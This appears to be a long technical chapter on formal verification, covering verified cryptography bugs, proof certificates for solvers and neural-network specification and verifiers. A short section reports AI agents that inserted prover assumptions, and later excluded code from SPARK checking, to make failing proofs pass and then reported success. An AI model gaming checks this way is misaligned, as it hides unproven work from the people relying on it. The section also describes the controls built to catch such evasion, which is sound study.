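A verified library can also contain code that never went through the proof checker. In February 2026, the consultancy Symbolic Software published several vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries by Cryspen, a company known for verified cryptography. In one, a 32-bit message counter wraps round to zero, so the library reuses numbers that must never repeat. Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. It said that one reported fault was in a fallback for a processor-specific instruction, and another was in an unverified wrapper around an older library.

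Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reports two errors in the specification of ML-KEM and one false lemma. The simplest error concerns rounding. ML-KEM stores some numbers in d bits and later expands them by multiplying by 3329 and dividing by 2^d. To round the result correctly, one adds half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing. The specification instead added 1664, half of 3329 rounded down, which is correct for the compression step, where the divisor is 3329. With d = 1, it expanded 0 to 832 instead of 0, and 1 to 2496 instead of 1665.

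Cryspen's program uses the right constant but its specification does not, so a proof that the program meets the specification should have failed. But the project's build settings made the prover accept the relevant proofs without checking them. Such settings also let the false lemma go unnoticed, which states that certain numbers ranging from 0 to 4095 fit in a single bit. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed both parts as fully verified.

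This is the critic's account, and Cryspen's reply came before it. The running program was correct in all three cases, so none of these errors put users at risk. Cryspen's statement about bugs in the code is still true if "code" excludes the specification and the proofs. The more serious charge is that the documentation claimed proofs that had not been checked. Anyone can test that charge by running the full check, which is an advantage of formal proofs over most other claims about software quality.

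### Agents that silence the prover

AI agents sometimes skip checks without being told to. SPARK has an instruction, `pragma Assume`, that makes the prover accept a statement as fact. It has legitimate uses, such as recording something known about a device. In Philipp's project, an agent that could not prove some conditions for ML-KEM inserted assumptions that made them pass, then reported success.

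Philipp found the assumptions when he reviewed the work, and he added a rule against them to the agents' instructions. The agents then began to mark code as outside SPARK, so the prover ignored it. He could not ban this completely, because code that communicates with the operating system often has to be outside SPARK. A simple search can list every assumption and exclusion in a program, but somebody has to decide which ones are justified.

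His next project, described in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), uses stricter controls. Reviewers approve a specification before other agents start working on the program and its proof, and software then blocks those agents from changing the specification. Each program comes with a list of everything it leaves unproved, and a tool compares the list with the code. A separate agent repeats all the checks from the beginning. When Philipp planted defects to test these controls, some got past the process tools in six places, which he then repaired.

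### Certificates for solvers

An agent rewarded for satisfying a verifier may also find a bug in the solver behind it. *Testing Dafny* (2022) distinguishes soundness bugs, which make a tool accept an incorrect program, from precision bugs, which make it reject too many correct ones. Soundness bugs are harder to notice, because users see when a program is rejected but have no reason to look for a wrong acceptance.

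Anyone can check a "sat" answer by substituting the solver's values into the formula, but an "unsat" answer has no values to substitute. The remedy is a *certificate*, a list of reasoning steps small enough for a simple program to check. Take four conditions on two true-or-false variables:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps. First, x must be true, because if it were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would then fail. Second, if x is true, condition 3 makes y true and condition 4 fails, so no values of x and y satisfy all four conditions. In a common certificate format, each step lists the conditions to use in order, so the checker does no searching and is short enough to verify.

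In Philipp's system, an "unsat" answer counts only if a verified checker accepts its certificate. AI agents wrote two checkers for most formats, a slow one in Isabelle and a fast one in Rust, which they verified with Verus. Verus relies on Z3, so the argument could be circular. Philipp therefore had the checkers certify Z3's answers about the checkers too. They accepted certificates for all 3,726 queries in the evaluation. These came from his own example programs and from the checkers, so the result doesn't show that the method would work as well on other people's projects. When Shah and colleagues made Z3 produce proofs for existing Dafny projects, it solved many fewer queries.

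The project also found soundness bugs in five solvers, including Z3, and in three existing proof checkers. It had to fix one of its own checkers too. Philipp's agents had proved the checker's decision correct, but the theorem did not cover the line that prints the verdict. A version deliberately altered to swap the two outcomes still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The theorem now covers the choice of which verdict to print, but the printing itself remains in the trusted base.

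### Finding the missing rule

A certificate covers only the requirements that someone wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines faults in which software breaks an implicit rule, often without crashing. Fuzzing rarely finds these faults because fuzzers usually detect only crashes. In the study, Claude Mythos 5 found many more of the 21 known bugs when the researchers gave it the rules that the bugs broke.

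The model had to submit an input for which the faulty and repaired versions of a program gave different results, so a plausible description of a bug was not enough. Help Net Security reports that the more traditional methods of fuzzing and *symbolic execution* found none of the bugs without the rules, even with the model's help. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular values and uses a solver to determine which inputs reach a given point. When the researchers supplied the rules, fuzzing found one bug, and symbolic execution confirmed two of the 13 that the model had found by reading the code.

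Newer models are better at inferring the rule. In plain code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of this increase comes from the newer models' memory of the older bugs, but the newer models also did better on the nine bugs that no model recognised, of which the three models found none, one and five respectively.

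Anthropic also used informal proofs to search current software for new bugs. The model found several dozen in the Rust compiler and more than a hundred in the component of Linux that checks whether small programs can safely run inside the kernel. One of the Rust bugs allowed code written entirely in safe Rust to read memory that the program had already freed. Verus relies on the Rust compiler to prevent such reads, so the bug is in the trusted base of many recent proofs.

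### The objections of 1979 and 1988

Critics of program proofs raised most of these problems decades ago. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a proof alone does not convince mathematicians that a theorem is true. Mathematicians also read one another's proofs, explain them to colleagues, simplify them and use the results elsewhere. Many published proofs contain errors, and this process finds them. The three argued that nobody would read program proofs, which are long and tedious, so their errors would not be found this way.

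De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line specification to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer still wouldn't know whether the specification captured what people wanted, or what would happen outside the conditions it assumed. They also doubted that proofs of small algorithms would lead to proofs of large systems, whose specifications are long, untidy and constantly changing.

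Dijkstra answered an earlier version of the paper with an essay called "A Political Pamphlet from the Middle Ages". He thought programmers should develop a program and its proof together, to keep the proof short enough for people to read. With proof assistants, mathematicians and programmers examine the kernel instead of the proof. The OSS-Verify proofs rely completely on this approach.

An error in a proof checker's kernel led it to accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. People found the error within three days because they had good reason to distrust the result. The social process that catches mistakes in proofs still worked, but here it caught one in the kernel. A false theorem about a company's memory allocator might have attracted no attention.

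Mathematics now has a much larger example. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this 1859 conjecture on 20 November, developed with Claude. A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean, and the formal statement of the theorem. The mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had held that people come to believe a theorem by understanding and using its proof, but in this case experts believed the theorem before that had happened.

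This answers their argument about unread proofs fairly well. AI agents also weaken their argument about changing programs, since an agent can redo a proof after each change. Their argument about specifications still stands. The Riemann hypothesis has a short statement that mathematicians have known for more than a century, so checking a formal version against it is manageable. The specification of an SSH program, by contrast, is a long document in English, and an AI agent misread the order of two fields in it.

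The American philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish only how an abstract machine behaves, because that behaviour is fixed by definition. The behaviour of a physical computer can be learned only from observation, so he concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

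Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to protest the publication of Fetzer's paper. A common reply was that Fetzer had refuted a claim nobody made, because everyone in the field knew that a proof depends on assumptions about the machine. Similarly, engineers calculating whether a bridge will stand deduce the loads from the laws of mechanics but learn the strength of the steel from experiments, and nobody thinks this makes the calculation pointless.

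Fetzer's distinction is correct, and it matters in practice. A formal definition of a processor is a claim about the world, so it can be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's work on xv6, for example, uncovered an error in the official definition of RISC-V. But thousands of programs can use the same definition, so each test it passes supports all their proofs.

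## Writing a precondition and postcondition for a neural network

A feed-forward network, in which numbers pass from each layer to the next and never back, is an easy kind of program for Hoare logic. It has no loops, so nobody has to find an invariant, and it always terminates, so partial and total correctness are the same. It is hard, however, to state what the network should do.

### A network as a program

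This program is a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

```
h1 := max(0, x1 - x2);
h2 := max(0, x2 - x1);
y := h1 + h2
```

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The claim that the output never exceeds 1 is then the triple

{0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1} h1 := max(0, x1 − x2); h2 := max(0, x2 − x1); y := h1 + h2 {y ≤ 1}

Substituting backwards through the three assignments turns the postcondition y ≤ 1 into max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1) ≤ 1. If x1 ≥ x2, the second term is 0 and the condition becomes x1 − x2 ≤ 1, which holds because x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least 0. The other case is the same with the inputs swapped, so the triple is true. With the postcondition y ≤ 0.9, the triple would be false, since the inputs 1 and 0 give y = 1.

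The same method works for any network built from weighted sums and ReLUs. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) translates each unit into the formula "z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z", where z is the unit's weighted sum and y is its output. The weights are fixed after training, so the formula is linear and an algorithm can decide it, though this may take far too long for a large network. A proof about real numbers also does not account for the rounding in a computer's arithmetic.

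### Properties that have a formula

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. As *Reluplex* (2017) describes it, the system receives the distance and direction of another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the advice it gave last. It then scores five possible pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right) and chooses the one with the lowest score.

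The developers originally stored the scores in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that imitate the table and need less than 3 MB in total. Each network handles one combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation, so it takes only the remaining five inputs.

The first published property of these networks is an *output limit*. If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a threshold. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, give the numbers:

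distance ≥ 55947.691 and own speed ≥ 1145 and intruder speed ≤ 60 implies score(clear of conflict) ≤ 1500

The left side is a precondition and the right side is a postcondition. Distances are in feet and speeds in feet per second, so the intruder is at least 17 km away. The property is quite weak because a score below 1500 need not be the lowest of the five. A network could satisfy it and still output an instruction to make a pointless turn.

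Under similar conditions, the second property requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score. The Reluplex verifier found violations in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reports a result. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and the violations were judged acceptable, so the specification was wrong. Another property requires that when an intruder is at a very different height and the previous advice was "weak left", the network should output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. The network violated this property on an input where it also disagreed with the original table, so the network was wrong, and the plan was to retrain it.

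*Monotonicity* means that raising one input never lowers the output:

for all x and x′, if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other inputs are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

A network that estimates the prices of flats, for example, should not lower its estimate when the floor area goes up and nothing else changes. The two-ReLU network above is not monotonic, because when x2 = 1, raising x1 from 0 to 1 lowers y from 1 to 0.

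A triple about one run of a network cannot express monotonicity, which compares two runs, as the proofs about timing leaks in cryptography do. The usual solution is to write a longer program that runs the network twice with separate variables:

{a ≤ a′ and b = b′} y := f(a, b); y′ := f(a′, b′) {y ≤ y′}

*Fairness* between paired inputs has the same form. Bollig's example is a network that decides on loans. Let K be the set of inputs that may legitimately affect the decision, such as salary, and leave gender and ethnicity out of K. The property is:

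for all x and x′, if xₖ = x′ₖ for every k in K, then f(x) and f(x′) give the same decision

Two applicants who differ only in gender must therefore get the same answer. The formula rules out only direct use of the sensitive input. A network that doesn't receive the applicant's gender satisfies it automatically, even if the network can infer gender fairly well from the other inputs.

*Local robustness* is the property that verification researchers have studied most. It fixes one input x and a distance ε:

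for all x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x)

The bars measure distance, often as the largest change in any single input. For the digit reader, with brightness running from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, x′ can be any picture in which no pixel is more than 0.1 lighter or darker than in x. Researchers are interested in this property because attackers can often make a classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that people don't notice. The safe distance differs from input to input. For one of five inputs to an ACAS Xu network, *Reluplex* puts it between 0.025 and 0.05.

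A network cannot be locally robust at every input unless it always gives the same answer. If a picture of a 3 gradually changes into a picture of an 8, the network's answer must switch somewhere, and the pictures just before and after the switch are almost identical. The global version of the property therefore requires only that the network's scores change little when the input changes little.

### Specification languages

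Verification tools need these properties in a form they can read. The standard format is VNN-LIB, which the tools in the field's annual competition use. Its first version could describe only one network with one input and one output array, and it had no precise grammar, so developers built tools that accepted incompatible variants. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a successor. Apart from a line with the version number, the claim about the two-ReLU network looks like this:

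```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

The last line negates the postcondition because the tool searches for a violation, as an SMT solver does. The word `real` lets the tool ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues included this option because many existing tools ignore rounding, and they accept that the result may be wrong for the network as it runs. Someone who wants a guarantee about the running network can declare a type such as `float32` instead.

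A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can declare several networks, or the same network twice, which is enough to express monotonicity and fairness. It can also compare two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after compression, and it can refer to values in the hidden layers. It cannot combine "for every" with "there is", so it cannot express, for instance, the property that for every possible output there is some input that produces it.

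CAISAR, a platform from the French research institute CEA-List, extends Why3, the tool that Filliâtre used to redo Turing's factorial proof. Its users can write the first ACAS Xu property as an ordinary contract, shown here slightly simplified:

```
requires { valid_input i }
requires { intruder_distant_and_slow i }
ensures  { result <= 1500.0 }
```

Ordinary code rescales the inputs before they reach a network, so the networks don't work with feet. A network's output must be multiplied by about 373.95 and increased by about 7.52 to give the score. The limit of 1500 therefore corresponds to a network output of about 3.99. Researchers call this difference between the expert's numbers and the verified ones the *embedding gap*. A mistake in the conversion may lead the tool to produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

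CAISAR builds the conversion into the network as extra operations, so the user can keep the original units. This makes verification harder. When Alberti and colleagues tried the ten ACAS Xu properties on one verifier, it proved six in the usual form but only two with the conversion included, and timed out on the rest. Another verifier reported counterexamples to three properties that are true. CAISAR can send one specification to nine tools, which makes such disagreements easier to notice.

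*Vehicle* (2022) presents a language that connects a network verifier, Marabou, to the proof assistant Agda. In Vehicle, a network is a function that users can apply but not inspect. Once Marabou has proved a property, a larger proof in Agda can use it as a lemma. Vehicle also records a hash of the network's file, which ties the lemma to those specific weights.

### Tasks without a formula

The postcondition "the network answers 'pedestrian' exactly when the picture shows one" has the same problem as the one for cats and dogs. VNN-LIB and CAISAR can express many conditions on pixel values, but nobody knows which one to write. Pictures of the same person from near and far, in a dark coat and a light one, or half hidden by a parked car have hardly any pixel values in common. A life-size advertisement on the side of a bus can give nearly the same pixel values as a person standing there, in which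 case the right answer depends on something outside the picture.

Bollig remarks that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we would probably no longer need a neural network. If a computer could evaluate a classifier's postcondition, a program could classify every input perfectly by trying each possible answer and returning the one that satisfied the postcondition.

The argument is weaker for other tasks. The ACAS Xu networks were useful even though the table they approximate was already a complete specification. Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding one when there are too many possible outputs to try, as with factoring a very large number. But a picture classifier has few enough possible answers to try them all.

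In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry list the lack of a specification among five obstacles to verifying AI. A verifier needs descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and a property to prove. They ask what that property could be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. They consider such a specification hard to write, and perhaps impossible if the task involves "a version of the Turing test", in which a machine has to pass for a human.

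Seshia and colleagues mainly proposed specifying the whole car instead of its perception component. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is a condition on positions, not pixels. The toolkit in *VERIFAI* (2019) follows this approach and evaluates a perception component by its effect on the system that contains it. But a proof about the whole car needs a description of traffic, weather and other drivers. Seshia and colleagues count writing that description as another of the five obstacles, because it may be impossible even to list all the relevant variables.

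For the component itself, they thought an approximate specification could be enough, and that software might infer one from examples of behaviour. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) does this for networks that choose the quality of streamed video or control how fast a computer sends data. The method records how existing conventional algorithms for these jobs behave, groups similar observations, and turns the common behaviour into conditions that a network should also meet. The conditions revealed previously unknown weaknesses in the networks tested. *AutoSpec* (2024) also generates specifications automatically, and reports that its specifications did better than those written by experts in four areas of application. Because specifications of this kind describe what existing systems do, a network may violate them by handling a situation better than the old algorithm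 did.

Another approach, from *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), is to use a second trained network as part of the specification. Let f be a network that steers a car and g a network that recognises stop signs. The property could then be:

for all pictures x, if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "decelerate"

This formula is precise because g is a program. The paper suggests that regulators or certification bodies could supply such networks. But g becomes part of the trusted base. If g fails to recognise a stop sign with snow on it, f can fail to stop for it without violating the property. A verifier might also report a picture of random noise that g mistakes for a stop sign, even though f's output on such a picture doesn't matter.

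### Local robustness as a substitute

Most researchers have settled for local robustness, because it doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. It only requires the network to classify similar pictures the same way, even if that classification is wrong.

A proof of local robustness covers only inputs close to the chosen ones. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the side switches many pixels along its edges between black and white, which changes them by far more than 0.1. A proof about the original picture therefore doesn't cover the shifted copy or the next picture somebody draws. Even a thousand such proofs are like very thorough tests, because they cover only the surroundings of a thousand inputs.

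The formula also uses the network's own answer as the one that nearby pictures must match, so a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post can still be robust around that picture. A network that answers "lamp post" to everything is robust everywhere. Researchers usually deal with this by counting only test pictures on which the network agrees with a human label, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the labels are.

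The third fault is that local robustness assumes the right answer stays the same within the distance ε, which can be false. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when only 20 pixels change. A network that classifies the 3 correctly and is robust to changes of that size must also classify the 5 as a 3.

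They tested this on a digit reader for which other researchers had proved an impressive result. On at least 87% of the standard test pictures, it gave the correct label and kept it under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. This is a large distance. A black pixel can rise from 0 to 0.4 and a white one fall from 1 to 0.6. (At 0.5, a plain grey picture would lie within reach of every digit, and no network could be robust around both a 3 and a 5.)

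Tramèr and colleagues altered test pictures within the 0.4 limit to make them look like different digits. A program made 100 of these pictures, and one of the researchers made 50 by hand. Forty people helped label them. On the automatic pictures, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on 63%. On the handmade ones, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof was correct, but for many of these pictures it guaranteed the wrong label.

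Training for robustness made this problem worse. Some pictures altered by at most 0.3 look like a different digit to people. An ordinary network's labels matched people's on 33% of these pictures, while the labels from a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 matched on none.

A smaller ε reduces the problem but also shrinks the area that each proof covers. A better measure of distance would always place two pictures of the same digit closer together than pictures of different digits. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the recognition task perfectly. With that measure and one labelled example of each digit, a program could classify any new picture by finding the nearest example. Defining "similar" this way is therefore as hard as writing the missing formula for "shows a 3".

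These experiments used simple black-and-white digits because in 2020 that was the only image task on which researchers could make networks robust to large changes. For photographs, networks were robust only to much smaller changes, which seldom alter what a picture shows. For changes this small, local robustness is a reasonable requirement, and a violation usually reveals a real fault. Tramèr and colleagues warn that the problem will arise in other image tasks as robustness improves.

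### Helpful, honest and harmless text

Developers of language models often want the answers to be helpful, honest and harmless. People agree much less about whether a summary of a contract is helpful than about which digit a picture shows. When Tramèr and colleagues included 100 unaltered test pictures of digits in a labelling task, everyone who labelled them agreed on 98. A picture of a digit also has a right answer, while a request to a language model can have thousands of good answers that share few words.

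Whether a statement is true depends on the world as well as on the text. "The bridge is open" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, so a postcondition about truth would need a formal description of whatever the model might be asked about. An honest speaker can be mistaken, so honesty needs a different postcondition, which would have to define which values inside the network constitute a belief. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a specification refer to internal values, but researchers have only partial methods for interpreting them.

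Whether an answer causes harm depends on what the reader does with it. A list of medicines that are dangerous in combination helps a nurse prevent an accident but could help someone else cause one, and both may ask for it in the same words.

Even local robustness is hard to apply to text. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewording can leave it unchanged, so counting changed words is a worse measure of similarity than counting changed pixels. A second language model that classifies answers as harmless or harmful could serve as the specification, as the stop-sign network did, but any proof would then depend on that model's classifications.

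Some postconditions on a model's text output are easy to state, such as that the answer is a correctly formatted table or doesn't contain a certain password. A few lines of ordinary code can check each answer and block any that fails, so there is little reason to prove from the weights that the network always meets them.

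## Algorithms that check a network, and how far they scale

A verifier for neural networks takes a network, a precondition and a postcondition, and tries either to prove the property or to find an input that violates it. A *sound* verifier never claims to have proved a false property, and a *complete* one can prove or disprove every property it is given if it has enough time. Trying every input would take far too long, so verifiers analyze the network's possible outputs for a whole region of inputs at once.

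### Three methods on the two-ReLU network

Suppose a network has units h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and output y = h1 + h2. When both inputs are between 0 and 1, y never exceeds 1. A verifier can try to prove this in several ways, but the one that needs the least computation fails to prove it.

*Interval bound propagation* computes a range for every value in the network, starting from the inputs. Here x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. h2 has the same range, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove y ≤ 1, because the method ignores that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs. h1 reaches 1 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, and then h2 is 0.

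A *relaxation* replaces each ReLU with a simpler condition that all its values satisfy. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its end points, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Using this for both units gives

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, which proves the property. For any range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l).

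Splitting into the cases x1 ≥ x2 and x1 < x2 also proves y ≤ 1, as in the earlier proof by hand. Splitting is exact, but the number of cases to check can double with each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, so n such ReLUs give up to 2^n cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it could have about 2 × 10^90. A ReLU needs no split if the bounds show that its input never changes sign, because it then either always passes its input on or always outputs 0 within the region.

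Some verifiers keep track of shared inputs with *zonotopes*, which describe every value as a fixed centre plus multiples of symbols that range from −1 to 1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) presents them as an efficient step beyond intervals. In the example, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5a and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5b. The output of each ReLU here lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2, so the verifier can write it as z/2 + 1/4 + e/4, where e is a new symbol for the error. When the verifier adds h1 and h2, a and b cancel, and y = 1/2 + (e1 + e2)/4, which lies between 0 and 1. The number of symbols grows with the number of undecided ReLUs, so verifiers drop or merge some of them to stay fast.

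### Branch and bound

Relaxation alone is often too weak. Take a network that limits its input to the range from 0 to 0.5:

```
h1 := max(0, z)
h2 := max(0, z - 0.5)
y  := h1 - h2
```

For z between −1 and 1, the output never exceeds 0.5. Since y subtracts h2, an upper bound on y needs an upper bound on h1 and a lower bound on h2. The line (z + 1)/2 provides the first. For the second, any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU, so h2 ≥ α(z − 0.5). Together they give

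y ≤ (z + 1)/2 − α(z − 0.5)

With α = 0, the right-hand side can reach 1. With α = 1/2, z cancels and the bound is 0.75. No other slope gives a tighter bound, so this relaxation cannot prove y ≤ 0.5.

Splitting on the sign of z is enough, so the verifier does not also need to split on the sign of z − 0.5. If z ≤ 0, both units output 0 and so does the network. If z ≥ 0, h1 is exactly z, and with α = 1 the bound becomes z − (z − 0.5) = 0.5.

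*Branch and bound* automates this procedure. The verifier computes bounds for the whole region. If they are too weak to prove the property, it picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem in two and computes tighter bounds for each half. It stops splitting a branch once the bounds prove the property there, and it ends the search if it finds a real counterexample. In the worst case it has to fix every ReLU, but the network is then linear in each branch and a standard algorithm can settle the question exactly. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, apart from rounding errors.

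The choice of α matters because a better slope can avoid thousands of splits. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes how two widely used methods choose it. CROWN picks each slope by a rule of thumb. α-CROWN starts from those slopes and improves them by gradient descent, the same method that adjusts a network's weights during training. A poor slope only makes the bound looser, so searching for better slopes cannot make the result wrong.

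### NP-completeness

A cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid the exponential number of cases, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Guy Katz and his colleagues proved in 2017. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, identify this as the obstacle to verifying larger networks. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, in this case by running the network on the supposed counterexample. Every other problem with this feature can be translated into it, so a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would solve them all. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

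Translating a logic puzzle into a network shows why verification is hard. Suppose we want to know whether a list of conditions such as "x or not y" can all be true together. Let the network's inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(y − x) outputs 1 when x is false and y is true, the only combination that breaks the condition, and 0 for the other three. The network adds up the outputs of one such unit per condition. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, it also adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs, a total that is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The conditions can all be true if and only if some input makes both totals 0, so a verifier that answered every such question quickly could also solve any puzzle of this kind quickly.

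The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't show that the networks people train are among the hard ones. It is also much weaker than Rice's theorem, because an algorithm for the problem exists and only its running time is in doubt. The theorem doesn't apply to incomplete verifiers, which can answer "unknown". Interval bounds take roughly twice as long to compute as the network's output, but a verifier that uses them often has to give that answer. Even networks built from logic puzzles can be manageable. In a 2026 competition, four verifiers solved all 100 such puzzles, which had up to 100 variables, within a time budget that averaged under two minutes per puzzle.

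### From Reluplex to alpha-beta-CROWN

Katz and his colleagues proved the theorem in the paper that introduced Reluplex, the verifier that found faults in the ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex extended the simplex method, a classic algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It first treated the input and output of each ReLU as unrelated variables and looked for values that satisfied the linear constraints. It then repaired the ReLUs whose input and output didn't match, one at a time, and split a ReLU into cases only if it needed repeated repairs. This avoided most of the 2^300 combinations, though some queries took days and some never finished.

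Its successor, Marabou, combines branch and bound with techniques from SMT solvers. When Marabou proves that a combination of choices is impossible, such as unit 3 being on while unit 7 is off, it can record the combination as a *conflict* and skip every later branch that contains it. Elsaleh and colleagues extended this method to a series of related queries. To find the largest safe distance around a picture, a verifier might first try 0.1 and then 0.05. A conflict from the first query also holds in the second, because the smaller region lies inside the larger one. Reusing conflicts made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast.

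The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN relies more on fast bounds. It works backwards from the output, as Dijkstra's weakest preconditions do, replacing each layer's values with linear expressions in the layer before until only the inputs remain. The "alpha" in its name stands for the adjustable slopes, and the "beta" for multipliers that carry the result of a split into the bounds. In the branch where z ≥ 0, for instance, adding βz to an upper bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0, and the tool looks for the β that makes the final bound tightest. These computations are mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many branches at once.

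### What the 2026 competition settled

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared such tools every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that alpha-beta-CROWN beat six other tools in 2025. It won again in 2026, against twelve others. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track queries (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, on a rented machine with a single GPU.

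The total hides large differences between the sets of queries. These are the winner's results on seven of the 24 sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Time limit per query | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
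| Photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large photograph classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic signs, with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu queries that once took days are now routine, and alpha-beta-CROWN often solves one in about two seconds. The sentence classifiers are also easy, and they make up nearly a third of the track. Without them, the winner's share falls to 91%. For the traffic signs, all 36 answers were counterexamples, so no tool proved a property.

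These figures don't measure the share of all pictures a verifier could handle, because the people who proposed the queries chose which ones to include. For the CIFAR-100 networks, for example, they left out the pictures that plain CROWN could verify.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 queries. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines most of the known techniques, and the organisers found no wrong answers from it in the main track. Several tools written by people made more errors. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner had one.

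Wrong proofs are hard to catch because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it. If no tool finds such an input, a false proof earns full points. One entrant, SobolBox, declares properties proved after only sampling the network and searching for extreme outputs, according to its developer, yet the organisers could show only two of its answers to be wrong. To expose more errors, the competition includes the logic puzzles, whose answers are known in advance, and a set of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

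### Parameters and undecided ReLUs

VGG16 has more than 30 times as many parameters as the CIFAR-100 networks, yet the verifier settled every VGG16 query and only four fifths of the CIFAR-100 queries. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty because the number of branches depends only on the ReLUs that the bounds leave undecided.

A network's parameter count and ReLU count can differ enormously. A *fully connected* layer from 1,000 units to 1,000 others has about a million weights but only 1,000 ReLUs. A *convolutional* layer applies the same few weights at every position in a picture, so a layer with one 3 × 3 filter for a 32 × 32 colour picture has 28 parameters and 1,024 ReLUs. VGG16 has both kinds of layer. Its last three layers are fully connected and hold about 90% of its parameters, but only 8,192 of its roughly 13.6 million ReLUs.

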